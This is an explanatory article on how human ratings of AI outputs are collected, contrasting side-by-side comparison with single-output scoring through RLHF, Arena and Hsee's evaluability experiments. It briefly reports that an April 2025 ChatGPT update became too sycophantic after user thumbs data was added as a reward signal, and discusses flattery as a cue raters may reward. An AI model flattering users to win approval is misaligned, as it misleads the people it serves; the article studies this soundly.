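# Comparing alternatives versus rating single outputs when humans supervise AI systems

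## How people's judgments of AI outputs are collected

Companies and researchers who build AI systems use people's opinions to train the systems to produce outputs that people like, and to rank finished systems against one another. The people who give these opinions, called raters, include paid specialists, ordinary chatbot users and volunteers.

Raters see an AI output either on its own, which is called separate evaluation, or alongside one or more others, which is called joint evaluation. The distinction comes from psychological research on how people value things, and it applies to almost every method of collecting judgments of AI.

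### From a judgment to a trained model or a ranking

Some outputs need no human judge, because a program can check, for example, whether the answer to a sum is right or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. A program cannot easily verify the creativity, pace and plot of an engaging story, an example from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). People can still tell a good story from a bad one, and Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is far easier than writing a good one.

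Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method built on that asymmetry. The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's text, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow instructions. Next, they sample two or more responses to the same prompt, which can differ because a model picks its words partly at random, and ask raters which they prefer. They use these preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, to take a prompt and a response and estimate, as a number, how much raters would like the response. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

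OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop in ChatGPT's training, which combines several reward signals. These include correctness, safety, and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

In the last step, a reward model replaces the raters, so its scores are likely to miss anything they overlooked. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, the reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into a single number, along with the rater's psychology and the interface on the rater's screen.

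Comparisons are also used to rank AI models. The best-known case is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models reply. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the visitor learns the models' names only after voting for the preferred reply. Arena's *FAQ* says the site turns these votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each contestant a strength score so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one contestant beats the other. Reward models commonly use the same idea, with individual responses as the contestants.

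A visitor's vote on Arena can help rank today's models, train an automatic judge of later ones, and inform a developer's next round of training. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers. Since July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, the site has also ranked models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences.

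### What the rater sees and how the rater answers

Collecting a judgment of an AI output involves two design decisions. The evaluation mode, separate or joint, determines what the rater sees. The response scale determines the kind of answer the rater gives, such as a thumbs-up, a choice, a score, or a list of marked errors. People often confuse the two because raters usually choose between two outputs but score one at a time, so "comparison" and "rating" sound like complete descriptions of a method.

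The number of answers a rater sees does not determine the kind of judgment the rater gives. ChatGPT users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one answer. Lambert describes a rater who scores a single response from 1 to 5, and a scale from 1 to 7 works the same way. Arena's voters choose between two answers. Raters can also score each of two answers shown on the same screen. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) collected scores of this kind in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*.

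| | The rater gives a verdict or a choice | The rater gives a score |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate evaluation** (one answer in view) | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one ChatGPT answer (OpenAI) | A score for one answer, on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 (Lambert) |
| **Joint evaluation** (two or more answers in view) | A vote for one of two anonymous answers (Arena) | A score from 1 to 5 for each of two stories shown as A and B (Singh and colleagues) |

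People shown a single answer can only approve or disapprove of it, while people shown two can say which is better without saying whether either is good. Lambert makes this point about preference data in general, noting that the chosen answer is the best of those shown and that all of them may be wrong.

Response scales also vary within joint evaluation. A five-step scale can run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while a scale with an even number of steps has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one answer. The resulting numbers can be confused with quality ratings, but a 4 on a comparative scale describes the relation between two answers rather than the quality of one. Lambert notes that early RLHF work at Anthropic recorded preferences on eight levels, then kept only which answer was preferred before training the reward model.

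The response scale also limits what people can later learn from the judgments. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two datasets of human preferences over sets of candidate replies. In PRISM, users score each candidate from 1 to 100, while in Community Alignment they only pick the best of four. Four replies form six pairs. If all four scores differ, they show which reply is preferred in every pair and by what margin. A single pick shows only that the chosen reply is preferred to each of the other three, whose order remains unknown.

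### Labels that hide the format

Singh and colleagues tested whether a model writes worse stories when the user reveals the requirements one at a time instead of all at once. Three raters read 50 matched pairs of stories and scored every story from 1 to 5 on craft, structure, originality, genre effectiveness and characterization. Each rater had both stories of a pair on screen, labelled A and B in random order, along with the full task and a checklist of its requirements. In the terms of the table, this is joint evaluation with a score. Singh and colleagues call it "pointwise", which could easily mislead readers because the word normally suggests one item at a time in this field.

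Another study, labelled "pairwise", used 30 other pairs. One rater per pair gave a judgment on a five-step scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better". The response scale was new, but the display was much the same as before and the evaluation mode had not changed, although the two studies' labels suggest that it had.

The study also used AI models as judges, and their scores are called "pointwise" too. Each model judge received one story at a time, whereas the human raters could see the other story. When Singh and colleagues compare the model judges' scores with the human scores, either the type of judge or the presence of the other story could explain a gap. This does not undermine the study's main comparison, because human raters saw both kinds of story under the same conditions, but the human scores are not evidence of how people judge a story alone.

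*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which compares reward models trained on scores with reward models trained on choices, also describes score collection as a procedure in which people rate responses individually. However, its own raters saw a prompt with two responses, scored both from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and then chose between them. The dataset is valuable for comparing response scales, but it cannot show how people score a response seen alone, because its raters always saw two.

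Ratings can also be mistaken for comparisons. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes collecting "pairwise comparison feedback" from a judge to build preference data, but the judge is a model that scores each response independently on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one, so the finished dataset consists of winning and losing responses even though the judge never compared them directly.

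General guides to evaluation tend not to separate whether raters see outputs together from whether they compare or score them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) puts pairwise comparison and the rating of individual outputs under one heading, the "evaluator task". This is reasonable for a checklist, but it leaves out the case where a rater sees two outputs together and scores each separately. The only safe way to tell what raters saw on the screen is to check the description of the procedure.

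### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

Side-by-side choice is the usual format in public arenas and in open preference datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which NVIDIA released in 2025, is among the largest recent datasets of human preferences, with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 participants in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters independently judged each sample on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also answer that neither response was valid, but Wang and colleagues removed every sample in which even one rater did so. This is reasonable for a dataset about preferences, but it leaves the clearest reports of a fault in both responses out of the reward model's training data.

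Smaller projects use similar screens. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, collected 821 usable judgments from 87 participants on a five-step scale with "about the same" in the middle. NVIDIA has its own arena tool, in which raters choose among five levels of preference, mark both outputs as bad, or skip the match.

Products more often collect judgments of one answer or one session. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with pairwise comparisons, among the most common ways to collect human evaluations. OpenAI added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it began to withdraw three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. When deciding whether to launch a new model, OpenAI also tests it on a small number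 of users and looks at both their thumbs ratings and their side-by-side preferences. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, asks users "How is Claude doing this session?" without showing them another session for comparison. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the survey as a measure of product satisfaction and says Anthropic does not train on the responses.

Arena has moved part of its work to separate evaluation. Its Agent Mode gives the user one AI agent, which plans and carries out a long task such as building a website, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Arena ranks the underlying models on signals from each session instead of asking these users to vote between two agents. The signals include whether the user confirms that the task is done and whether praise outweighs complaint. Another signal, recovery from failed commands, involves no human opinion. The published figure is still comparative,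 because it measures how far a model is above or below the average model, but no user saw the models side by side. Other evaluators of agents may well do the same, because two such long sessions would be hard to compare, although one leaderboard is weak evidence of a trend.

Rubric scoring, the third format in wide use, breaks quality into separate criteria, and the judge marks each one. Singh and colleagues' model judges, for example, scored each requirement of a story 0 if it was missing, 0.5 if it was partly met, and 1 if it was fully met. Arena has trained image generators on a mixture of five million pairwise votes and rubric-based rewards. A rubric is a response scale and does not determine the evaluation mode, since a judge can fill one in while viewing a single output or several.

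AI models often judge outputs in place of people. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025), which describes an IBM tool for setting up such judges, identifies rubric-based assessment and pairwise comparison as the two most common approaches. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation. Results from model judges still need to be considered separately from results from people. A person scoring a single answer is influenced by memories of other answers, a limited attention span and a personal sense of what deserves a 4, while a model judge may have different weaknesses.

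This account covers only what companies and researchers publish. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the proportions of human and AI judgments used for the latest models are unknown. Good data is also expensive, with a small contract with a data vendor costing about $500,000 by his estimate. Yet he calls interface design more an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes to the interface affect the judgments.

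Showing raters two answers instead of one is a large change to the interface. Raters might score answer A higher than answer B when they see each alone, but prefer B when they see the two together. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. A developer who found one would have to decide which judgment to train on, and counting votes would not help. The developer would need to know which attributes of an answer raters tend to notice in each format and which they tend to miss.

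## Why some attributes count for little when an output is judged alone

People can want more of something and still not know whether the amount in front of them is a lot. Christopher Hsee, who studies decision-making at the University of Chicago, started from this fact in the 1990s to explain why some attributes count for little when an option is judged alone. He developed the explanation through experiments on used dictionaries, job candidates and crockery. None of them involved AI, so applying his findings to people who judge AI outputs is a prediction.

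Evaluability is how well a person can tell whether a value is good or bad with nothing to compare it with. People can understand a value perfectly and still be unable to judge it. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) illustrates this with a traveler in a country whose prices are unfamiliar. The traveler knows what $50 is worth and would rather pay less than more, but may not know whether $50 a night is a bargain for a hotel there. Someone who lives near the hotel would know at once, so evaluability depends on the person as much as on the attribute.

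### The evaluability hypothesis

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) considered pairs of options in which each has one advantage over the other. For example, one second-hand music dictionary might have more entries and another a better cover. Few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

People who see only one of the dictionaries will form much the same opinion of its number of entries whichever one they see. The difference in what they would pay therefore comes from the covers, and the dictionary with the good cover gets the higher price. People who see both dictionaries notice that one has twice as many entries, and this now affects what they would pay. They learn little new from comparing the covers. If they care enough about entries, and the difference is large enough, they will pay more for the bigger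 dictionary than for the neater one, which is a preference reversal.

Hsee called this reasoning the evaluability hypothesis. It predicts that joint evaluation will favor the option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute, while separate evaluation will favor the option that is better on the easy-to-evaluate one. A reversal in the opposite direction would count against the hypothesis.

Hsee asked 116 students at two universities in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said what they would pay for each, while the rest saw and priced only one. Students who saw both offered more for the dictionary with 20,000 entries, but among those who saw only one, offers were higher for the like-new dictionary.

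The second half of that result is weaker than the first. The gap in separate evaluation had a p-value of 0.1, so if people valued the two dictionaries equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But Hsee's main test was whether the gap changed between the two formats, and that change was far too large to attribute to chance.

In a further experiment, 112 students imagined that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could work in KY, an invented programming language. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade point average of 3.0 on the five-point scale used at the students' university. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 on average and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered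 the experienced one $26,800 on average and the one with better grades $32,700.

Seeing both candidates raised the experienced programmer's salary by $6,400 and lowered the other's by only $1,500. The students already knew how to judge a 4.9, but they couldn't judge the number 70 until they saw it next to a 10. Here too, one half of the result is weak, since the $2,000 gap in joint evaluation had a p-value of 0.1, while the gap in separate evaluation was clear.

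Hsee also checked whether the students found KY experience harder to evaluate than grades. After naming a salary, those who had seen one candidate rated, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of how good each value was. The ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY experience. Without this check, Hsee could have labeled an attribute "hard to evaluate" only because it had counted for little.

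Hsee and colleagues' hypothesis assumes that people care about the attribute, that more of it is always better (or always worse), and that people know which. A student who compares the dictionaries can see that one has 20,000 entries and the other 10,000, but must already believe that more entries are better. Some attributes of an AI answer plausibly meet these conditions. For example, most raters would agree that an answer is better if it covers more of what the user needs. Length does not meet them, because extra words can be useful detail or padding. Disputed facts do not meet them either. If two answers give different doses of a medicine, a rater can see that they differ but may not know which is right. That problem belongs with the evidence on finding errors.

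### How background knowledge changes a judgment

If evaluability depends on what people know, giving them knowledge should change how they judge a single value. Hsee and colleagues tested this on 294 students, who played university admissions staff. Each student rated the academic potential of one foreign applicant, Jane, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken an exam in her own country, and all the students learned that the exam was a good measure of academic potential and that higher scores were better.

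The experimenters varied Jane's score (1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400) and what they told students about the exam. Some students learned only her score. Others also learned that the average score was 1,250, and others that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. Each student saw only one score for Jane.

| What students knew about the exam | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
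| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score (1,250) | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores (1,100 and 1,400) | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only that higher was better rated the best possible score just 0.7 points above the worst, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had no grounds for calling any score good or bad, so they stayed near the middle of the scale. The slight rise probably reflects guesses based on other exams.

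Students who knew the average rated scores of 1,100 and 1,200 about equally, and 1,300 and 1,400 about equally, with a jump between the two pairs. They could tell whether Jane was above or below average but had little idea how far. Students who knew the worst and best scores could place every score, and all four ratings differed reliably. The gap between the lowest and highest rating grew to 5.26 points, more than seven times the gap among students who knew neither.

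The width of a range should matter as well. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business-school applicants with scores of 590 and 610 on the admissions test. Evaluators who believe scores run from 550 to 650 should see a bigger difference between the applicants than evaluators who believe scores run from 400 to 800. So an instruction that gives people a range also affects how much a given difference counts, and a badly chosen range could make a trivial difference look important.

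As in the table's first row, responses were nearly flat in a 1992 survey, conducted outside the laboratory, that Hsee and colleagues discuss. People said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Presumably these people would all have agreed that saving more birds is better, but none of them had a sense of what a large number of drowned birds would be. *When Is More Better?* (2005) adds that, besides low evaluability and separate evaluation, relying on feeling instead of calculation makes people less sensitive to quantity.

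Attributes with only two possible values are often easy to judge alone. An employer who reads that an accountant is not certified knows that this is the worse of the two possibilities. AI outputs have such attributes too, like whether a program runs or whether a chatbot refused a request. The hypothesis predicts that raters will give these about the same weight in either format, but that quantities will be much harder to judge alone. For example, a rater who is not a lawyer doesn't know how many court cases are relevant, so they can't easily tell whether the number a legal summary mentions is high or low.

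Few raters, however, know as little as the students who were seeing Jane's exam for the first time. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. Paid raters who have scored hundreds of answers to similar questions probably have a rough sense of the range, while a chatbot user who presses thumbs-up once a month probably doesn't. Hsee's separate-evaluation experiments, in which each person saw only one option, should therefore predict the casual user's behavior better than the professional's.

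### Turning the reversal off

The dictionary and programmer experiments found reversals in the direction Hsee predicted, but they do not establish that evaluability caused the reversals, because experience and grades differ in many other ways. To test for this cause, Hsee had to keep the options the same and change only how easy an attribute was to judge.

Hsee asked 98 students to make offers on one or both of two televisions, whose tags gave numbers for clarity and warranty. One television scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. He first told the students only that higher numbers were better, so neither number meant much alone. The clearer television drew higher offers in both formats, though the gap in separate evaluation was not significant. He then told them that the warranty number was a length in months. Students who saw both televisions still offered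 more for the clearer one, but those who saw only one offered more for the longer warranty. Making the warranty easier to evaluate had produced a reversal between the formats, although the gap in separate evaluation was again not significant (p = 0.12), and every student answered the two versions in the same order.

The experiment with CD changers, machines that hold and play several compact discs, is better designed because different students received each version. Hsee asked 202 students how much they would pay for a changer that held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, for one that held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%, or for both. He explained that distortion measures sound quality and that less is better. Half of the versions added that distortion on most changers ranged from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst.

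| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| **No range given**, separate evaluation | $212 | $256 |
| **No range given**, joint evaluation | $228 | $204 |
| **Range given**, separate evaluation | $222 | $177 |
| **Range given**, joint evaluation | $222 | $186 |

Without the range, the students reversed their preference. They paid $44 more for the 20-disc changer when they saw one machine and $24 more for the 5-disc changer when they saw both. With the range, they preferred the better-sounding changer in both cases, by $45 when they saw one machine and $36 when they saw both.

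Nearly all of the change in separate evaluation came from the 20-disc machine, whose valuation fell by $79. A distortion of 0.01% sounds tiny, and people need to know the range to see that it is close to the worst on the market. For this pair, one sentence of background made distortion count slightly more than displaying a second machine had.

The students' ratings of how well they could judge the distortion figure rose from 1.98 to 2.53 on the four-point scale, still well below the 3.2 or so they reported for disc capacity. This partial knowledge was enough to remove the reversal.

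The result also weakens an older explanation, the prominence principle. On one reading of this principle, people give more weight to the more important attribute when they see options together. But knowing the range did not make sound quality more important, so importance alone cannot explain why the reversal disappeared. The CD changer experiment is the most useful of Hsee's studies for people who design rating tasks, because it suggests that a well-informed rater might get the benefit of a comparison without seeing a second output.

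### When people pay more for less

All of these options involve a trade-off, so a student who preferred the neater dictionary was not making an obvious mistake. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, removed the trade-off. He asked 104 students what they would pay for a set of dinnerware in a clearance sale at a shop where sets usually cost $30 to $60. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set.

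Students who saw only the larger set offered $23.25 on average, and students who saw only the smaller one offered $32.69. Students who saw both offered $32.03 for the larger set and $29.70 for the smaller. The number of usable pieces meant little to students who saw only one set, but they could easily tell that broken crockery was bad.

The same thing happened with ice cream. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so that it rose over the rim. Among 69 students, those who saw only one serving would pay $1.66 for the larger, underfilled one and $2.26 for the smaller, overfilled one. Those who saw both would pay $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller. Hsee again found a reversal after repeating the experiment with life-size drawings and no measurements, and with a larger serving that exactly filled its cup.

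In these cases people judged the amount against the nearest reference, such as the size of the cup or the number of pieces in the box. Hsee also told 83 students about a farewell gift from a friend, either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50 or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The students rated the friend who gave the scarf as more generous, with an average of 5.63 out of 6 against 5.00 for the coat. The price ranges misled them into comparing each gift with others of its kind, when generosity depended on how much the friend had spent.

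In describing the less-is-better effect, Hsee points out that no student saw both sets of dinnerware and knowingly chose the worse one. Only the experimenter could see that one was better. A developer who collects scores for single AI answers from different raters and then ranks the answers by score is in the same position as the experimenter. Almost none of those raters might endorse the ranking if they saw the answers together.

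The effect should fade under some conditions. Hsee expected people to value the larger serving at least as highly as the smaller one if both overflowed their cups. He also expected people in the ice cream business to be less susceptible, because they know what 8 ounces is worth without looking at the cup.

### Replications, field evidence and a partial failure

The effect has replicated very well under separate evaluation. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the gift experiment with 7,646 people, adjusting the prices for inflation and converting them to local currencies where necessary. The average generosity rating was 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than the 0.69 they calculated for Hsee's original experiment. Nobody in the replication saw both gifts, so it did not test whether comparison corrects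 the judgment.

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's gift, ice cream and dinnerware experiments with 403 people. They registered their plans in advance and tested both separate and joint evaluation. In separate evaluation, people again valued the lesser option more highly in all three experiments. The effect was larger than Hsee's for the gifts, somewhat smaller for the dinnerware (0.76 standard deviations against 0.97) and less than half the size for the ice cream (0.32 against 0.74).

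In joint evaluation, people who saw both servings of ice cream still preferred the larger one, but the standardized effect fell from 0.92 to 0.33. For the dinnerware it fell from 0.37 to 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.23, so the experiment did not establish that people preferred the larger set. In a 2025 SIPS conference talk about the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, the speaker concluded that the supposed mechanism behind the effect may lack support.

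That conclusion seems partly right. Comparing the sets did move people in the direction Hsee predicted, from a strong preference for the smaller dinnerware set to no clear preference. But if people had only had trouble judging the number of plates, they should have easily preferred the larger set once they could see that it contained all of the smaller one. The broken pieces evidently still put them off. Showing a second option may therefore weaken a misleading cue without overcoming it, so joint evaluation of AI outputs may not reliably produce the objectively better choice.

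Later evidence also counts against Hsee's expectation about experts. List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, studied sports card markets and found the same phenomenon, under the name "more is less", among professional dealers, who value such cards for a living. Their knowledge may well reduce the effect, but it does not reliably eliminate it.

Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found this effect in law professors too. The professors judged candidates for academic posts from their CVs. Adding publications in middle-ranking journals to one in a higher-ranking journal lowered their opinion of a candidate judged alone, but raised it when they judged the same candidate beside another.

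Weaver and Garcia attribute this to people averaging in separate evaluation and adding in joint evaluation. A middling publication lowers the average quality of a CV but raises the total. In another of their four studies, each extra piece of mildly favorable information lowered the overall impression in separate evaluation and raised it in joint evaluation, in roughly equal steps. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the CV result, because law professors know how good a middle-ranking journal is. Averaging would also help explain why the broken saucers made people value the dinnerware so much less.

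The prediction can be tested on AI outputs. Suppose an answer makes three excellent points, and a longer version adds two that are correct but minor. The longer version should score lower when each rater sees only one version, but raters who see both should prefer it.

Psychologists first studied preference reversals using gambles. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) reports two experiments in which participants either chose a gamble to play or set a minimum selling price. With both kinds of response, participants preferred gambles with more variable payoffs when they saw them separately, but less variable ones when they saw them in pairs. The response scale made no difference here, although other experiments have found reversals between choosing and rating when the display stays the same.

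### Other explanations

Other explanations account for some experiments at least as well as evaluability does. In 1992, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White published the earliest demonstration of a reversal between the two formats, using a dispute between neighbors. In one settlement the participant would get $600 and the neighbor $800, and in another each would get $500. When participants saw both settlements, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when they rated them one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

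Evaluability offers one explanation: people find it hard to tell whether $600 is a good settlement, but they easily notice that the neighbor is getting more. Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed instead that people *want* to be treated fairly but think they *should* take the larger sum, and that separate evaluation gives them more freedom to do what they want. Hsee and colleagues accept that this may be right for choices between money and fairness, but object that it does not generalize. There is no way to say in advance whether a programmer's grades are a "want" or a "should", and the conflict between the two does not explain why a sentence about distortion ratings made a reversal disappear. The neighbor experiment is also less well controlled than the programmer experiment, because its participants chose in one format and rated in the other.

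Another explanation serves mainly to fill a gap in Hsee's theory. When people see an option alone, they tend to compare it with what is typical of its category. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people to judge the importance of a blood cancer among the elderly, the use of cyanide to catch fish on coral reefs, or both. People who saw both causes thought the cancer more important, but when each person saw only one, the reefs got the higher rating. A rare cancer of old age seems minor compared with other threats to human health, while cyanide on a reef seems serious compared with other environmental problems. People who saw both causes compared a human disease directly with damage to a reef.

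The same habit would affect scores for single AI answers. A rater might compare a limerick with other limericks and a tax explanation with other tax explanations, and so score a delightful limerick above a competent tax explanation that is worth far more to its reader. This is again a prediction, and it matters mainly to developers who compare scores across different prompts. Most preference data comes from comparing answers to the same prompt, which belong to the same category.

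Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, pointed out that the options in the earlier experiments differ in two ways at once, so a reversal cannot show which attribute's influence changed. KY experience might have gained weight in joint evaluation, or grades might have lost it. Li and Hsee therefore studied options that differ in only one way. They also introduced a second property, justifiability, meaning whether people believe they ought to base the decision on the attribute.

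Li and Hsee found that attributes that are justifiable but hard to evaluate, such as the number of programs a candidate has written, have more influence in joint evaluation. Separate evaluation gives more influence to attributes that are easy to notice but that people think should not count, such as whether a candidate belongs to a minority that suffers discrimination. When two candidates appear together and differ only in such an attribute, people can see that it would be driving their preference, and they give it less weight. Four experiments, one of them in a natural setting, supported both findings.

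Justifiability makes the theory much more relevant to surface features, the properties of an output that are unrelated to the criterion raters are supposed to apply. Flattery is easy to recognize and pleasant to receive, but few raters would defend it as a reason to call an answer accurate. If Li and Hsee are right, flattery should help an answer more in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation, provided that raters notice it when they compare. The prediction is less certain for a confident tone, because raters who take confidence as a sign of knowledge might consider it a good reason to call an answer accurate. Comparing answers would then give them no reason to discount it.

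*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) brings much of this work into a broader account of when people respond to different values of something they care about, such as their income or the temperature of a room, and when they mispredict how strongly they or others will respond. *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation* (Lu and Hsee, 2018) describes three influences on evaluability that work together: whether people see options jointly or separately, what they know about the attribute, and the nature of the attribute. The attribute's nature matters because people judge some things by an inborn sense and others by standards they have to learn. People can tell that a room is too cold without seeing a second room, but most would need help to judge the size of a diamond.

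Hsee and Zhang apply the theory to phenomena as different as people's neglect of how long an experience lasts and their errors in forecasting their own feelings. But a known result is easy to explain by deciding afterwards that one attribute was harder to evaluate. The strongest evidence therefore comes from experiments, like the one with CD changers, in which the researchers decided in advance which attribute would be hard to evaluate and then varied how hard it was.

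Developers can do less about the nature of an attribute than about the other influences on how raters judge AI outputs. People have no inborn sense of how many sources a research summary should cite, or how many unusual inputs a piece of code should handle. A developer must therefore either show the rater another output or teach the rater what good and bad values look like.

### An illustration with two AI answers

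Students rating lectures are in much the same position as people rating AI answers. In the Dr. Fox studies, students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers who conveyed little than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Herbert Marsh, an educational psychologist, suggested in 1984 that students can judge expressiveness and clear speech in a single lecture because they have heard many speakers, but have no similar basis for judging how much content a lecture should contain. He predicted that students would judge content more accurately if they compared lectures with high and low content.

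An invented example, numbers included, shows how the same thing could happen with a chatbot. A user asks what to check before signing a lease, and a housing lawyer would list 12 things. A plain answer lists 9 of them in flat, slightly awkward sentences, while a polished answer covers 6 of those 9 in warm, well-organized prose. Everything in both answers is true, and raters are told to score from 1 to 7 how completely each answer meets the user's need.

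Assume that a rater's score starts at 4, that good style adds 0.6 and that poor style subtracts 0.6. Coverage adds or subtracts an amount that depends on how many points the answer makes compared with 7.5, the midpoint between the two answers:

score = 4 + *w* × (points covered − 7.5) ± 0.6

The weight *w* is how much one extra point is worth to the rater. In separate evaluation, *w* might be only 0.1, because a rater who sees a tidy list of six points has no reason to suspect that there are six more. When the rater compares two answers side by side, they can see that one includes points the other leaves out, and *w* might rise to 0.6. If the rater judges one answer alone but has the lawyer's list of 12 points, *w* might be 0.5.

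| | Plain answer, 9 points | Polished answer, 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in view (*w* = 0.1) | 3.55 | 4.45 |
| Both answers in view (*w* = 0.6) | 4.30 | 3.70 |
| One answer in view, with the lawyer's list (*w* = 0.5) | 4.15 | 3.85 |

The polished answer scores 0.9 points higher than the plain one when raters see one answer at a time, and 0.6 points lower when they see both. Its style gives it a fixed advantage of 1.2 points. The plain answer has three extra checks, each worth *w* points, so raters prefer it once *w* exceeds 0.4. The lawyer's list has the same effect as the second answer, as did the range of distortion ratings for the CD changers.

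The ranking does not always reverse. If style were worth 2 points instead of 1.2, the polished answer would win by 1.7 points when the answers are rated separately and by 0.2 when they are compared side by side. Raters would still be more sensitive to coverage in the side-by-side comparison, but anyone who looked only at which answer won would miss this. The example also assumes that style has the same effect in both formats. Li and Hsee's work suggests that the effect might shrink in joint evaluation, because raters told to judge completeness would find it hard to defend a preference for warm prose.

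The example assumes that raters can recognize a useful check. A rater who does not know that a lease should say who pays for repairs might mistake that item for padding and count it against the plain answer. The lawyer's list would help that rater, but the polished answer would not. A comparison also would not help with the three checks missing from both answers, because neither answer would remind the rater of them.

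## What side-by-side comparison magnifies and what it hides

In most of the experiments on evaluability, comparing two options helped people use information they would otherwise have ignored. But comparison can also make people care about a difference they would never notice if they saw only one option. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) describes a man choosing between two equally expensive pairs of loudspeakers, one that suited his furniture and one that he found ugly. A salesperson encouraged him to compare them in a soundproof room, where the ugly pair sounded slightly better, so he bought it. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, and the speakers' looks annoyed him so much that he moved them to the basement.

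### Distinction bias

People who compare options overestimate how much the difference between them will matter to someone who experiences only one, a mistake Hsee and Zhang call distinction bias.

Their explanation starts from the ratings of Jane's exam scores, where students who knew only the average could not tell how far a score was from it. People who see two values can also see the gap between them. Comparison should therefore exaggerate differences of degree, such as a salary of $70,000 against one of $60,000, but not differences between good and bad, such as an interesting job against a tedious one. Whether a difference is one of degree or one between good and bad depends on the reference point. Returns of 2% and 20% on an investment are both gains, but an investor who knows that the average return was 11% will see the first as bad and the second as good.

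To test this, Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy each would make them. The other students each saw one figure and said how they would feel.

| | No copies sold | 80 copies | 160 copies | 240 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four figures in view | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
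| One figure in view | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four sales figures thought that selling 240 copies instead of 80 would add 5.2 points to their happiness. Among students who saw only one figure, the difference was 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Comparison shrank the gap between selling nothing and selling 80 copies, from 5.0 points for students who saw one figure to 1.7 for those who saw all four, because 80 sales looked poor next to 240.

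Some of this may come from the response scale, because people who rate four clearly ordered outcomes from 1 to 9 tend to use most of the range. But when a professor's grade for the book, from A to D, replaced the sales figure, the two groups' ratings were almost identical. Students know what a C means without seeing the other grades.

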